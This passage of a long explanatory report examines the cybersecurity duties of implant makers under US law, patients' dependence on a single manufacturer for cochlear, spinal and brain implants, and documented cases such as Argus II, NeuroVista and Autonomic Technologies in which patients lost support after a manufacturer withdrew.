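Applications to run a clinical trial aren't on the section's list either. The current US trials of Neuralink, Synchron and Paradromics therefore don't by themselves trigger the duty to provide patches, even though their participants may depend on remote updates more than most patients with approved implants.

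### What the FDA only recommends

The FDA issued its current cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026, replacing the June 2025 version. The agency classed the revision under a category for minor changes and clarifications, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026). Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* that the revision replaced references to the FDA's old quality rules with references to new ones based on an international standard.

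In the guidance, the FDA uses "must" for steps that a statute or regulation requires and "should" for steps it recommends. A maker may skip a recommended step and meet the legal requirements in another way.

| Matter | What section 524B requires | What the FDA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws | A plan to monitor, identify and address them | Named staff, regular security tests and a timeline for patches |
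| Patches | Regular patches, and urgent ones for critical flaws | Ways to test and distribute patches quickly |
| Software components | A list of them | The date when support for each component ends, and its known flaws |
| End of support | No separate rule | Advance information for users and a process for transferring the risk |
| Clinical trials | No duties from a trial application alone | A component list, an account of the update process and a warning in the consent form |

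The FDA recommends that makers examine the whole route an update takes from the server to the device. Its example is a server that sends software to a clinic's programmer for heart implants, the part of the route that failed in Medtronic's case. The agency also recommends that makers plan for interruptions during installation and consider releasing security patches separately from new features. To show how well their process works, they should measure how long it takes to fix a flaw and then how long it takes to get the patch onto devices already in use. Both figures matter because a finished patch doesn't protect devices that haven't received it, as was the case for three-quarters of Abbott's devices.

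The FDA also recommends that makers keep the tools they used to build and test the original software. Without them, a company may have the source code for a ten-year-old implant but be unable to build a reliable update from it. Makers should maintain licences for other companies' software and plan for a supplier going out of business.

The recommendations on end of support are harder to apply to implants. The FDA accepts that makers may eventually be unable to provide patches. It asks them to tell users in advance if they know or expect a date, to explain that users' risk will increase over time, and to consider whether users, particularly patients, can take on that risk. A hospital can move an old monitor to an isolated network or replace it, but a patient with an unsupported brain implant may only be able to disconnect it, live with unpatched flaws or have surgery.

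The FDA recommends that consent forms for trials cover cybersecurity risks. A good form would also include who will repair a flaw found after the study ends, but the recommendation doesn't mention this. The agency says a full plan for managing security flaws could be helpful in a trial application, but does not specifically recommend one.

### Who provides patches after the sponsor dissolves?

Section 524B places its duties on "the sponsor" of an application and doesn't name anyone to take over if the sponsor ceases to exist. A company that bought the device and its FDA approval would probably take on the duties with them. If nobody bought them, no one would be left to carry out these legal duties to protect patients.

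If the maker of a spinal cord stimulator closes and a researcher later finds a flaw that lets someone nearby change the stimulation, the government can publish a warning and clinics can tell patients how to reduce the risk. A clinician may also be able to turn off some wireless functions if the programming device still works. The FDA could penalise a company that refused to provide a patch, but a penalty won't get a patch from a company that no longer exists, and section 524B doesn't require the agency to write one itself.

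The FDA recommends that makers keep control of their source code throughout a device's life, for example through escrow, in which an independent third party holds a copy. Escrow guards against losing the code, but it doesn't by itself give a hospital or another company the right to use it. Whoever took over the updates would also need the build tools, people who understood the implant, money for testing and, if the device checks signatures, the signing key. A maker that wants patients to receive security fixes after it closes would have to arrange all of this beforehand.

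## Dependence on a single manufacturer

A person with a working cochlear implant usually depends on its manufacturer for every later processor, cable and software update. This is called vendor lock-in, meaning that the user can't change supplier without great expense or hardship, which for an implant may include surgery. A locked-in user may still get excellent service from the manufacturer, unlike in abandonment, where patients who can't keep their implant safe and working by themselves get no support.

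Lock-in differs from brand loyalty. If every maker's processor worked with a patient's implant and cost the same, buying again from her present maker would show loyalty. As things are, she has to buy from that maker, so her repeat purchases don't show what she prefers.

### What ties a user to one maker

Several obstacles usually act together, and removing one may not be enough to let the user leave.

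| Layer | What ties the user to the maker | What another supplier would need |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors and coils | Plugs, leads and coils fit one maker's parts | Exact dimensions and electrical limits |
| Radio link | The implant responds to one format of instructions, sometimes encrypted | The format and any keys |
| Clinician's programmer | The maker supplies it only to clinics, and it works only with the maker's own devices | A programmer approved for that implant |
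| Copyright and patents | The law may forbid copying the software or making a compatible part | A licence, or the patents' expiry |
| Trained staff | The clinic knows one maker's software and relies on its representatives | Training and local support |
| Maps and decoders | They suit one person using one implant | The data, the model and documentation for both |

Not all of this lock-in is deliberate. Every manufacturer has to choose a format for its radio link, for example, and the choice causes lock-in only if others can't learn or use that format.

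### Why one maker's processor can't drive another's implant

Cochlear implant makers use different radio frequencies to send instructions through the skin, and different codes to specify the electrode and the amount of current, so someone who put another maker's coil over her implant would most likely hear nothing. They also use different numbers of electrodes and different units, so a level of 140 in one maker's map doesn't represent the same current as 140 in another's.

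Even one company's products may not work together without extra engineering. Cochlear (2014) said it needed a new coil and special firmware to make its Nucleus 6 processor work with the Nucleus 22, an implant from the 1980s. It had not adapted the previous processor, the Nucleus 5, for these users. The newer Nexa implant has its own versions of Cochlear's processors, while Cochlear offers people with older implants a separate model, the Kanso 3. A company therefore has to decide whether a new processor is worth adapting for each old implant.

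### When the maker retires a processor

An implant can outlast several processors. In the United States, Cochlear stopped selling parts for the Nucleus 7 processor after 31 January 2026 and no longer repairs Nucleus 7 processors that are out of warranty (Cochlear, *Need some help with your Nucleus® 7 Sound Processor?*). It did the same with the Nucleus 6 after March 2023 (Cochlear, *Need some help with your Nucleus® 6 Sound Processor?*). For people on Medicare and some Medicaid plans, Cochlear promises to repair the Nucleus 7 until it is both out of warranty and has reached five years of use (Cochlear, *Nucleus 7 end of service*).

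A retired processor keeps working, but a broken part can make it unusable. The user then needs a new processor, and only Cochlear makes one that fits. Cochlear therefore controls when the old model becomes unrepairable and what the replacement costs, though insurers and health services may negotiate the price.

In a document for professionals about the Kanso 1, Cochlear (2024) argued for retiring old models because managing many products and parts makes clinics' work more complex. It gave clinics about twenty months' notice. It also made an exception for people with its oldest implants, who can still get their Nucleus 7 repaired because Cochlear has no newer processor for them. Cochlear is treating these patients well, but they can't switch to another company and have no obvious way to make it continue.

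### What happened to Oticon Medical's users

Oticon Medical, the hearing implant division of the Danish group Demant, was the smallest of four cochlear implant suppliers in most of the European countries that the European Commission's *Case M.10966* (2023) examined. In October 2021, Oticon Medical found serious performance problems in its main range, the Neuro Zti, and recalled about 4,000 implants. Its sales had been falling since 2019, and it was losing money. In April 2022, Demant announced that it would leave the hearing implant business and sell the division to Cochlear.

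Oticon Medical went on selling a few implants after that. According to the European Commission, these went mainly to patients who already had an operation scheduled, needed to replace an Oticon implant, or had one in one ear and wanted another in the other. New patients could choose a company that was staying in business, but for someone who already had one Oticon implant, a second brand would have meant using two kinds of processor and two fitting programs. This probably explains why some people still chose a maker that was about to leave the market.

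Competition authorities took two years to review the sale. Cochlear's *Response to CMA Notice of possible remedies* (2023) warned the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that 20,000 Oticon users could be "left stranded". Demant's *Response to the CMA Notice of Possible Remedies* (2023) said that the company would close its cochlear implant business if the CMA blocked the whole sale, leaving users worse off. The danger was real because no other company made processors for Oticon implants, though both companies had a motive to stress it because they wanted the sale approved.

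The CMA blocked the sale of Oticon's bone conduction devices, which send sound through the skull, but approved the cochlear implant sale on 17 May 2024, according to the timeline in the CMA's *Cochlear / Oticon merger inquiry* (2022). HHTM's *Cochlear Completes Acquisition of Oticon Medical’s Cochlear Implant Business from Demant* (2024) reported a headline price of zero.

Demant's list of what Cochlear would receive indicates what a company needs to support another company's implant. It includes staff, a factory in Nice, fitting software, surgical tools, processors and patents. Demant would also license patents it was keeping and provide services for a transitional period. A rival trying to make a processor for Oticon's users without Demant's agreement would have had almost none of this.

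Cochlear's promises to its new users have limits. On its support page, Cochlear offers repairs and replacements of the existing technology "for as long as feasible". Medical Device Network quotes Cochlear's chief executive promising new processors that will let the "vast majority" of users move to the company's platform, which implies that some won't be able to. When it agreed to the purchase, Cochlear (2022) said it would take on no liability for problems arising from the Neuro Zti recall. A user with a faulty implant may therefore need Cochlear for a new processor but have to seek compensation from someone else.

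The new processor was still in development when Cochlear registered a trial, *The Performance of Different Sound Paths in Adult NeuroZti CI-users*, due to start in February 2026. Cochlear plans to test 20 French-speaking adults. During one visit of about three hours, each will try Cochlear's sound processing and their current Oticon processing, take speech tests in quiet, and rate comfort and satisfaction. Cochlear acknowledges in the registry entry that switching to its processing could affect sound quality and speech understanding.

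People who have heard through one system for years may need weeks to get used to another, so the new processing could do worse in a single-visit trial than it would after practice. The trial also won't show how well people understand speech in noise. If some users do much worse even after practice, Cochlear will have to decide whether to maintain the old system for them.

### What it costs to leave

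A patient who switches manufacturers needs a new device and an operation, then has to recover and learn to use a different system. For a spinal cord stimulator, recovery takes weeks, and New Atlas' *Brain implants are going obsolete, like old phones. What happens next?* estimates the cost of surgery and a replacement device at about $40,000, a figure taken from a 2022 article in *Nature*. That figure is plausible, since *Spinal Cord Stimulation Explantation and Chronic Pain* (2025), a review of published studies, puts the cost of implanting a stimulator at $35,000 to $70,000 and of revision surgery at $15,000 to $25,000.

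A high switching cost lets a maker charge more, or offer less, without losing its existing users. Suppose a maker starts charging $1,500 a year for software that a rival includes free. If leaving costs $40,000, the user has to save that fee for almost 27 years before switching pays off:

40,000 / 1,500 ≈ 26.7

She would do better to switch when her battery runs out, because she will need surgery then anyway. If replacing only the pulse generator costs $20,000, switching to a whole new system costs an extra $20,000, and the time needed to recover that extra cost falls to about 13 years. If a standard connector let the rival's generator fit the leads already in her body, the extra cost could be close to zero, which could save her more than a large discount from the rival.

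The calculation leaves out the risk of surgery and the possibility that the new device works less well. It also assumes that she pays for the switch herself. An insurer might pay to replace a stimulator that has failed but refuse to pay to replace one that still works.

The 2025 review found removal rates of up to 38% for spinal cord stimulators. Patients often had the device removed because it didn't relieve their pain enough. Most of these patients were giving up on the treatment, so the figure doesn't show that switching manufacturers is easy.

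### How much bargaining power doctors have

Hospitals and doctors have the most influence before the operation, but even then they may have little power to bargain on patients' behalf. In the UK, the surgeon usually makes the final choice of cochlear implant brand after considering the patient's preferences. Yet the CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by Cochlear Limited of the hearing implants division of Demant* (2023) found that the National Health Service and clinics were unlikely to have buyer power because there were so few suppliers.

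Some American doctors describe a similar imbalance. *How physician relationships with neurotechnology companies impact clinical practice* (Parsons, Mwobobia and colleagues, 2026) draws on hour-long Zoom interviews with 13 physicians who treated patients with neurotechnology. Nine had used implanted brain stimulators, six implanted BCIs and one cochlear implants. The interviews followed a guide but left room for other topics. The researchers drew themes from the transcripts, and two coders then applied them to all the interviews.

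Five of the 13 described how companies' priorities strained relationships that doctors depended on. One said that companies want doctors' business, but that this gives a doctor only "a miniscule amount of power". The same person said that doctors can study and use a generic drug without the original company's full cooperation, whereas a device maker keeps control of the hardware and software.

The interviews also show how lock-in affects a clinic's daily work. One physician needed three tablets to program three companies' devices. None of the tablets connected to the hospital's electronic records, so staff copied settings by hand or pasted in screenshots, which could introduce errors. Another physician said a manufacturer wanted to charge for equipment used to test an implant during surgery. A clinic takes on some of these burdens again with each brand it offers, which is a reason to offer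 fewer.

However, the doctors didn't all see themselves as powerless. All of them reported some benefit from working with companies, and one compared choosing a device to choosing a product in a shop. Both views can be right, because a doctor may have several stimulators to choose from before surgery but no alternative supplier for the device once she has implanted it.

The study by Parsons and colleagues can't show how common these problems are. All 13 physicians had ties to the industry, and 12 also did research involving it. The study recorded their views of companies and didn't measure the effect on patients.

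### Could a BCI user take her decoder elsewhere?

A BCI user who wants to change supplier may want to take her recordings, the trained decoder and the software that retrains it. How useful these are depends on whether she keeps the implant.

If she keeps it and changes only the company that provides the software, the old decoder could in principle carry on working. But the new company would need to know exactly what the implant sends. Take the two-electrode cursor decoder from earlier, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At rest, the electrodes record 10 and 25 spikes per second and the cursor stays still. If the new software reads the electrodes in the opposite order, it calculates

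0.5 × 25 − 0.2 × 10 = 10.5 cm/s

and the cursor shoots to the right while she rests. When she tries to move right, the electrodes record 18 and 20, so the software calculates 0.5 × 20 − 0.2 × 18 = 6.4 cm/s and the cursor slows down. The decoder file is intact, but without a description of the input it is useless. A real system has hundreds of electrodes and several steps of filtering, and the new company would have to reproduce all of them.

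If she gets a different implant, the trained weights lose most of their value because the new electrodes record from different neurons, and she would have to calibrate again. Her old recordings might still help to train a model that learns from several implants, and her vocabulary, preferred settings and record of corrected sentences could transfer more easily. With a new cochlear implant, an audiologist could use the old map as a rough guide to the patient's hearing but would have to measure new T and C levels.

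European law gives her a better claim to the recordings than to the decoder. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, users of connected products can obtain the data their use generates and have it sent to another company. The Act covers medical devices on the market, but it doesn't generally extend to information that a company derives from the data with its own complex algorithms. A maker could argue that a trained decoder is such information. Participants in a trial of an experimental BCI may not have this right even to their recordings, and would have to rely on data protection law and the trial's terms.

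A useful right to portability would cover the user's labeled recordings, the latest decoder, and enough documentation to run and retrain it. The maker could reasonably keep a general model trained on other people's data, as long as the user could take the part fitted to her.

### The case for shared standards

Saver and Saver recommend that the industry develop interoperability standards, so that parts from different makers work together. Their example is batteries, which would be much easier to replace if every company used the same ones. Standards could also let an old implant work with newer technology and let another clinic take over a patient's care. Parsons and colleagues similarly suggest that companies making similar devices share components or software.

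Manufacturers compete to supply external processors to people who already have some types of bone-anchored hearing implant, but people with cochlear implants don't have this kind of competition. A traditional bone-anchored implant is a fixture in the skull, usually with a post through the skin, and the external processor makes it vibrate. Oticon Medical tells professionals that its Ponto implants work with other brands' processors and calls this "Freedom of Choice". *Upgrade to the Baha® 7 Sound Processor*, from its rival Cochlear, advertises a processor directly to Ponto users and compares size and battery life.

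Users can switch to a rival processor because the fixture has no electronics, and the processor needs only to attach to it and vibrate. Newer "active" bone conduction implants create the vibrations inside the head, and the CMA expected a shift towards them. Unless manufacturers agree on a common link between processor and implant, users who get them could lose the freedom to switch to another maker's processor.

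Compatible parts are of little use if only one company sells them. Cochlear and Oticon Medical together supplied 90–100% of the UK's bone conduction devices, so a merger would have left Ponto users choosing between two brands owned by one company. This supports the CMA's decision to block the bone conduction part of the sale. Compatibility also explains why the decision did Ponto users less harm than a similar one could have done to Oticon's cochlear implant users. Business News Australia's *UK regulator approves Cochlear's $170m Oticon acquisition with a catch* quotes Cochlear's chief executive saying that its processors already fitted Ponto implants, but that it would have to develop new ones for Oticon's cochlear implants.

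### What copyright and repair laws allow

US copyright law generally forbids breaking a digital lock that protects software or other copyrighted work, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. Since 2015, an exemption has let patients get data from their own implants. In 2021 the Librarian extended it to people acting on a patient's behalf and added another for the diagnosis, maintenance and repair of medical devices. The Librarian renewed both in 2024, and they last until the next round in 2027.

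These exemptions help less than they seem to. "Repair" means restoring a device to its original specifications, with any authorised changes, so it wouldn't clearly cover installing a rival's decoder. The exemptions allow someone to break a digital lock but don't allow companies to sell tools for doing so. They also don't require the maker to supply passwords, manuals or parts, or to sign an outsider's firmware repair. Patents and FDA rules would still apply.

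State repair laws address part of this problem for other products by requiring makers to supply parts, tools and manuals. But the laws passed in New York (2022), Minnesota (2023) and Oregon (2024) all exclude medical devices. Colorado passed a repair law for powered wheelchairs in 2022, so states can write such rules for equipment people physically depend on. A similar law for implants could start with chargers, cables and external processors, because a failed repair to these wouldn't usually require surgery.

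### Safety, liability and security

Makers can give good reasons for keeping control. A wrong charger could overheat, and a rival's processor could send a harmful current. If parts from two companies fail together, it may be hard to tell who is responsible. Opening the radio link could also give attackers more opportunities.

Pacemaker manufacturers have shared a standard connector, IS-1, since the early 1990s, so when a pacemaker's battery runs down, a surgeon can often leave the lead in the heart and attach a new generator from another company. Each manufacturer can test its own part against the standard, which makes it easier to determine who is responsible for a fault. Patients' lives depend on these connections, so safety alone is a poor reason to reject standard connectors for brain and spinal cord stimulators. Some makers of these stimulators already sell adapters for certain competitors'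 leads.

But the pacemaker example also supports part of the makers' argument. A lead and a generator that fit together may not be approved for use together in an MRI scanner, because the scanner can heat the lead and makers generally test their own combinations. A patient with mixed parts may therefore find it harder to get a scan. The standard also did little to open up the software, and clinics still need each company's programmer to adjust its pacemakers.

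A standard for using cochlear implants with other companies' processors would have to cover the radio link as well as the coil. The implant itself should also enforce a maximum current, regardless of the processor's commands. This limit would protect against many processor errors, though not against poor sound. Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) are changing too quickly for a common electrode design, and a premature standard could hold back better designs. Makers could more easily agree now on how to export recordings and describe a decoder's inputs.

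The security objection is weakest when it depends on keeping the radio format secret. Web browsers use published encryption methods, and an attacker who knows the method still needs the key. Secrecy also didn't prevent outside researchers from finding the flaws in Abbott's pacemakers. A more reasonable worry is that someone could steal keys from any additional company with access. An implant could limit this risk by accepting a new supplier only after the patient and clinic approve it, with a key that works only on that patient's device.

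## What happened to patients when manufacturers withdrew

Since 2001, some makers of neural and sensory implants have shut down or discontinued products while thousands of people still had them in their bodies. Some patients lost the software that adjusted their device, others lost spare parts or expert help, and participants in one trial lost the implant itself.

### What counts as abandonment

In September 2023 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held a meeting on neural interfaces where participants debated what "abandonment" means. Okun, Marjenin and other experts then worked out a definition, which they published in April 2024 in *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment*. They define abandonment as failing to actively support the medical needs of patients who, through no fault of their own, lack the medical, technical or financial means to keep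 a long-lasting implant safe and effective.

The group first searched PubMed, a database of medical research, with eight pairs of terms such as "abandonment and deep brain stimulation". Only 7 of the 734 articles it found dealt with the abandonment of neurological devices, so the definition rests mostly on the judgement of its 11 authors, who included two people with implants, three neuroethicists, a neurologist, a regulatory specialist and a neurosurgeon who had founded a device company. The search focused on stimulators for the brain, the spinal cord and the vagus nerve, so it could easily have missed articles about cochlear and retinal implants.

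Any one of four failures can amount to abandonment:

1. Patients don't learn, when they give consent, what plans exist for medical, technical and financial support during and after a trial, or that there are none.
2. Those responsible don't provide reasonable support until the end of the implant's labelled lifetime.
3. They don't deal with an immediate need, such as an infection or a device that needs reprogramming, and the implant may become unsafe or less effective as a result.
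4. A trial fails, the consent process didn't cover continued access to the implant, and the people running the trial make no reasonable effort to arrange access and support for participants who benefit.

The first part is too broad on its own, because it would count a company as having abandoned its patients if it forgot to describe its plans but looked after every patient for life. It makes more sense to treat poor disclosure as a separate wrong that leaves patients unprepared for abandonment.

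The second part has a different weakness because the maker sets the labelled lifetime. Suppose a stimulator has a labelled lifetime of ten years and its maker stops all support in year six. Under the second part, the patients have been abandoned. If the labelled lifetime were five years, the second part would not apply, even though the patients would be in the same position. The third part would still cover someone whose device needed reprogramming.

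### When withdrawal isn't abandonment

A device is obsolete when something better has replaced it. Cochlear's retired Nucleus 7 processor is obsolete, but most of its users can get a newer processor that works with their implant, so Cochlear hasn't abandoned them. Saver and Saver go further than Okun's group and count obsolescence as a form of abandonment, because moving to a newer model can require costly and risky surgery. That is reasonable for a patient who has no affordable way to keep the old device working, but not for one whose manufacturer still supports her outdated implant.

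Ending a trial isn't in itself abandonment, even if the trial fails. Okun and colleagues set three conditions: researchers should tell participants from the start that the trial may stop because the device is unsafe or ineffective, tell them when it does stop, and direct them to other accepted treatments. If a stimulator for chronic pain works no better than a sham treatment, withdrawing it spares patients the risks of a useless device. But a trial measures results across a group, and some participants may be doing well even when the group as a whole is not.

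A company can also shelve a device that works. Okun and colleagues describe "buy and block", in which a company acquires a treatment to keep it off the market, and note that this is legal. Shelving mainly harms future patients, who never get the device, but it also abandons people who already have one if nobody maintains it.

### Argus II: the implant stayed and the support shrank

Second Sight, a California company, made the Argus II for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, a rare inherited eye disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a processor worn on the belt, which sent power and instructions to electrodes on the retina. Users saw up to 60 points of light, which could help them find a doorway or follow a pavement. According to ClearOne's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), European regulators approved the device in 2011 and the FDA in 2013, and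 more than 350 people received it. It cost about $115,000 in Europe, and Medicare, the US health programme for older and disabled people, paid about $150,000.

Second Sight had invested more than $300 million in visual prostheses over 24 years, but the Argus II brought in under $32 million in seven years, according to Foundation Fighting Blindness' *Second Sight Agrees to Merger to Maintain Retinal and Cortical Prostheses Programs* (2022). In May 2019 the company decided to stop making the device and concentrate on Orion, an implant that stimulates the brain's visual cortex and could serve many more blind people.

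Patients had reason to expect better support than they got. On its website, Second Sight called the Argus II "ever-improving" and advertised future hardware and software upgrades. Its chief operating officer, Patrick Ryan, told the San Fernando Valley Business Journal that the company would support patients "for as long as they need it".

In March 2020 Second Sight announced that it was laying off more than 80 of its 108 employees, and it stopped offering upgrades. By May it had 12 staff. Patients said they learned of the change second-hand, not from the company, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, which summarises an *IEEE Spectrum* investigation. That November one man's processor shattered, and he had to appeal to other people to find a refurbished one. Ross Doerr, another user, told Science Friday he had learned from years of using equipment for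 disabled people that "lifetime support means the life of the company making the promise".

Second Sight didn't end support completely. In February 2022 its acting chief executive said that users could still email the company and that it would replace broken glasses and processors case by case from limited supplies. He also acknowledged that the cuts had made it difficult to maintain the earlier level of support. Users could keep an implant that might fail at any time and could interfere with MRI scans, or have an operation to remove it. StatNano (2023), in a repost of a later *IEEE Spectrum* article, reported that some users built working systems from leftover parts and a few had the implant removed.

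The FDA could do little about this through its approvals. In February 2021 it approved changes to the external parts of the system, for a version called the Argus 2s (FDA, 2021). Second Sight had applied in November 2019, before the layoffs. By the time of the approval, the company had stopped making the implant and had lost most of the people who could have supported new equipment. It is unclear how many users received the new parts.

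Responsibility for Argus II users has since passed through several companies. In 2022, Second Sight merged with Nano Precision Medical, which was developing drug-releasing implants, to form Vivani Medical. Before the merger, the head of Nano Precision Medical said the combined company would try to do what was ethically right about existing devices, but called Second Sight's past "simply not relevant to the new future". Vivani put the visual implants into a subsidiary, Cortigent, and cut staff again in October 2023. Cortigent then completed neither a public offering nor a spin-off (Koff, 2026, *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home*).

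In July 2026 Cortigent agreed to merge with ClearOne, a publicly listed former maker of conferencing equipment with almost no remaining business. By September Cortigent had five full-time employees and no revenue, and its finances raised doubt about whether it could keep operating. ClearOne hoped to raise $10–15 million from investors to repay a loan, develop Orion and a stroke device, and fund general expenses. It did not list support for Argus II users as a purpose, although general expenses could include it.

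The software was probably the most durable part of the Argus II. A processor with a stable program and undamaged hardware could keep working without its manufacturer's support, and ClearOne says many people used their implants for more than ten years. Users first lost the prospect of improvement, then most of the supply of parts and expert help.

### Autonomic Technologies: the adjusting software went

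Autonomic Technologies, another American company, made a stimulator for cluster headaches, which cause attacks of extreme pain. The company collapsed at the end of 2019, leaving more than 700 people with the implant, according to *Building resilience when neural implants are abandoned* by Kouvas, Coenen and colleagues. Patients and their doctors lost access to the proprietary software that recalibrated the stimulator, and they couldn't keep the treatment effective without it.

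Patients also lost access to parts. Neurotech Reports' *Leave No Patient Behind* (2020) cites a European doctor who had implanted the device and reported in *The Lancet* that patients were suffering devastating attacks because they couldn't get simple spare parts. A user with unusual skills could get around some of these problems. Russo's *Help in a technological no-man's land* reports that Markus Möllmann-Bohle, an electrical engineer, has kept his own device running with great effort.

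Accounts differ on why the company stopped and what happened next. Russo says it ran out of money in late 2019. Saver and Saver say it halted its clinical trials that year and then refused users permission to adjust the protected software. Both could be true, since a company without money can't continue a trial, and its owners or creditors may want to keep the software exclusive so they can sell it. The financial explanation fits the other evidence better than a decision to drop a failed product, because Neurotech Reports lists the implant among therapies that still worked when their makers closed.

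The disagreement about access matters more to patients. Saver and Saver write that users got the software back after another company had bought the intellectual property and the FDA had granted a "breakthrough device" designation, but they give no date. The designation speeds up development and review but doesn't put a device on the market or oblige anyone to supply software, so it can't have restored access by itself.

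In November 2025 Russo reported that most users' devices had stopped working long ago and that these people were in severe pain again. Most likely, the new owner made access possible in principle, or for some users, but too late to help most of them. A person whose remote control had broken or whose doctor had moved on to other treatments would gain little from renewed permission to use the software. Nobody appears to have published how many of the 700 got a working device back.

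### NeuroVista: Rita Leggett's implant came out

NeuroVista developed an implant that recorded brain activity and warned people with epilepsy when a seizure was likely. Fifteen people received it in a trial in Australia. Kouvas and colleagues report that it met the trial's criteria for enabling the warnings in 11 of them.

One participant was Rita Leggett, an Australian woman who had lived with erratic seizures for years. The warnings helped her manage them. Then investors worried about the risks and the continuing cost, and NeuroVista ran out of money. Okun and colleagues date its insolvency to August 2013. Nobody was left to monitor the implants or replace their batteries, and the participants were advised to have them removed.

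Leggett wanted to keep her NeuroVista implant. Saver and Saver report that her husband offered to buy it, but the company refused, partly because the device contained proprietary parts. Surgeons eventually removed it against her wishes, which she described as like losing a part of herself.

There was a medical argument for removal. A brain implant that nobody monitors can become infected or fail, and a planned operation is usually safer than an emergency one. A participant whose device had never given useful warnings had little reason to accept that risk. In Leggett's case, however, the argument depends on nobody being able to look after the implant, which was true only because NeuroVista had not arranged for anyone to take over. A hospital with batteries, the software and some money might have been able to maintain it. That does not settle whether she had a legal claim to keep the device.

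Argus II users could wait and see how long their unsupported retinal implants lasted, but Leggett could not choose to keep her device. She had another operation and lost both the implant and its warnings. Her reaction also shows that assessing the harm requires more than counting seizures, although we can't tell from one person's account how common such a strong attachment is.

### Pixium Vision: a buyer continued the work

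The retinal implant PRIMA is the hopeful case. Its developer, the French company Pixium Vision, announced two feasibility studies in 2017 and began a pivotal study in 2020. Pixium and Second Sight planned a merger in 2021 but did not complete it. Pixium went into court-supervised liquidation in January 2024.

Science Corporation announced in April 2024 that it had bought the PRIMA technology. The pivotal study's results came out in October 2025, and the company launched the implant in Europe in July 2026, about two and a half years after Pixium's liquidation. This chronology comes from ClearOne, whose planned subsidiary Cortigent competes with Science Corporation, but ClearOne gains nothing by making a rival look successful.

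It is less clear what the trial participants lost. Between January and April 2024, the maker of their implants was in liquidation and the technology's future owner was unknown. Broken glasses could have been hard to replace during those months, but whether anyone went without support is undocumented. ClearOne says it bought "certain" technology assets, and a buyer can acquire patents and designs without taking on every promise the old company made to patients.

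A buyer also needs a reason to step in. PRIMA had a pivotal study under way and treats a common disease, macular degeneration. The Argus II treated profound blindness caused by a rare disease, and its maker had already decided the market was too small. Supporting the 350 people who depended on it would have cost any new owner money. A buyer is therefore most likely to rescue patients when the product still has commercial prospects, which have little to do with how much patients need it.

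### Five more companies

Kouvas and colleagues list several other failures. The last column of the table also draws on Neurotech Reports for NeuroControl.

| Company and implant | People with the implant | What happened | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroControl (US): stimulator that restored hand grasp in tetraplegia | More than 250 | Closed in 2001 for financial reasons; technical support ended | Case Western Reserve University and the Cleveland FES Center supported users for many years |
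| Retina Implant (Germany): implant under the retina | 38 | Closed in 2019, although 14 of 15 trial participants had improved light perception | No rescue reported |
| Nuvectra (US): spinal cord stimulator for pain | More than 3,000 | Filed for bankruptcy in 2019 | Cirtec Medical bought the intellectual property, withdrew the device from sale in 2021 and opened its proprietary information to companies seeking approval for similar devices |
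| EndoStim (US and Netherlands): stimulator for digestive disorders | No figure given | Ended its trial and entered insolvency in October 2019; clinical and technical support ended after 14 January 2020 | Announced an FDA breakthrough designation in 2022 and has emerged from insolvency |
| Stimwave (US): spinal cord stimulator for pain | Thousands | Filed for bankruptcy in June 2022 | A court convicted and sentenced its former chief executive; in 2025 patients were still awaiting the outcome of a legal case |

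EndoStim's recovery as a business didn't necessarily help its existing patients. A revived company can spend its new funds on the next version of its implant, and a patient who needed reprogramming in February 2020 may have given up on the old one before the company returned. Cirtec generously opened Nuvectra's proprietary information, but another company would still need money and regulatory approval before it could help a patient in pain.

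NeuroControl's users probably fared best. After they lost their manufacturer, engineers and clinicians who understood the system were willing to keep maintaining it. Neurotech Reports stresses that the two institutions had no obligation to do so.

### When a trial ends and the company survives

Patients can lose support even when the manufacturer is solvent. St. Jude Medical, which Abbott later acquired, tested deep brain stimulation for severe depression in the BROADEN trial. It stopped the trial after a review at six months found no statistically significant improvement over a control group. Forty-four participants believed the stimulation had helped them and asked to keep their implants.

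The company had agreed at the outset to pay for removing the device or, for participants who kept it, for a rechargeable battery. This was more than many sponsors of the time offered, but it didn't cover maintenance or further surgery. Saver and Saver report that some participants couldn't afford these. Those participants had the implant and a battery but couldn't be sure of continuing the treatment.

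The sponsor didn't abandon participants by stopping the trial, since it had good evidence that the device wasn't working for the group over that period. Its refusal of all further help to the 44 is harder to defend. The sponsor could fairly doubt that the stimulation had caused any improvement, because depression often improves by itself and people who have put their hopes in a treatment may wrongly credit it. But that doubt isn't evidence that it was safe to let the treatment lapse in someone who had been severely depressed for years and was now well. A doctor could have tested whether the stimulation was helping each person by carefully lowering it, with a plan to restore it if symptoms returned. This would have required the same support that some participants couldn't afford.

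Six months, or four weeks, may also be too early to judge an implant. Northstar Neuroscience tested a stimulator for recovery after stroke, and its large trial missed its main target at four weeks. The company closed in 2009. The stroke trial's failure also affected people in a separate Northstar trial, for depression. Neurotech Reports says that several of them then had to have their implants removed despite good results.

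Orion, the successor to the Argus II, had a more orderly end. Cortigent extended its small trial to more than six years and closed it in March 2025. Three of the six participants had their implants removed after the third year, and a fourth had theirs removed when the trial ended. The company's safety monitors concluded that the reasons for the first three removals were unrelated to the device or the surgery. It is unclear what support Cortigent, which has five employees, can give the two participants who still have implants.

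### The US research cuts of 2025

Carol Seeger recovered from years of severe depression after receiving an experimental brain stimulator in a trial. When the battery later died, her insurer refused to pay for a new one, and she relapsed. After about four months, her hospital helped her get the device working again, according to UNB's *NIH funding cuts threaten patients with experimental brain implants*. Surgery to replace a battery can cost more than $15,000. Brandy Ellis, who joined a trial of the same treatment, has had her batteries covered so far but fears that a future claim will fail.

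In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled hundreds of grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. One was for a project meant to prevent cases like Seeger's, though the cuts didn't cause her relapse. Gabriel Lázaro-Muñoz, a Harvard researcher who co-wrote the 2024 definition, was using the grant to bring researchers, device makers and policymakers together to work out how to support participants after trials. According to UNB, hundreds of people have experimental implants and no guaranteed support.

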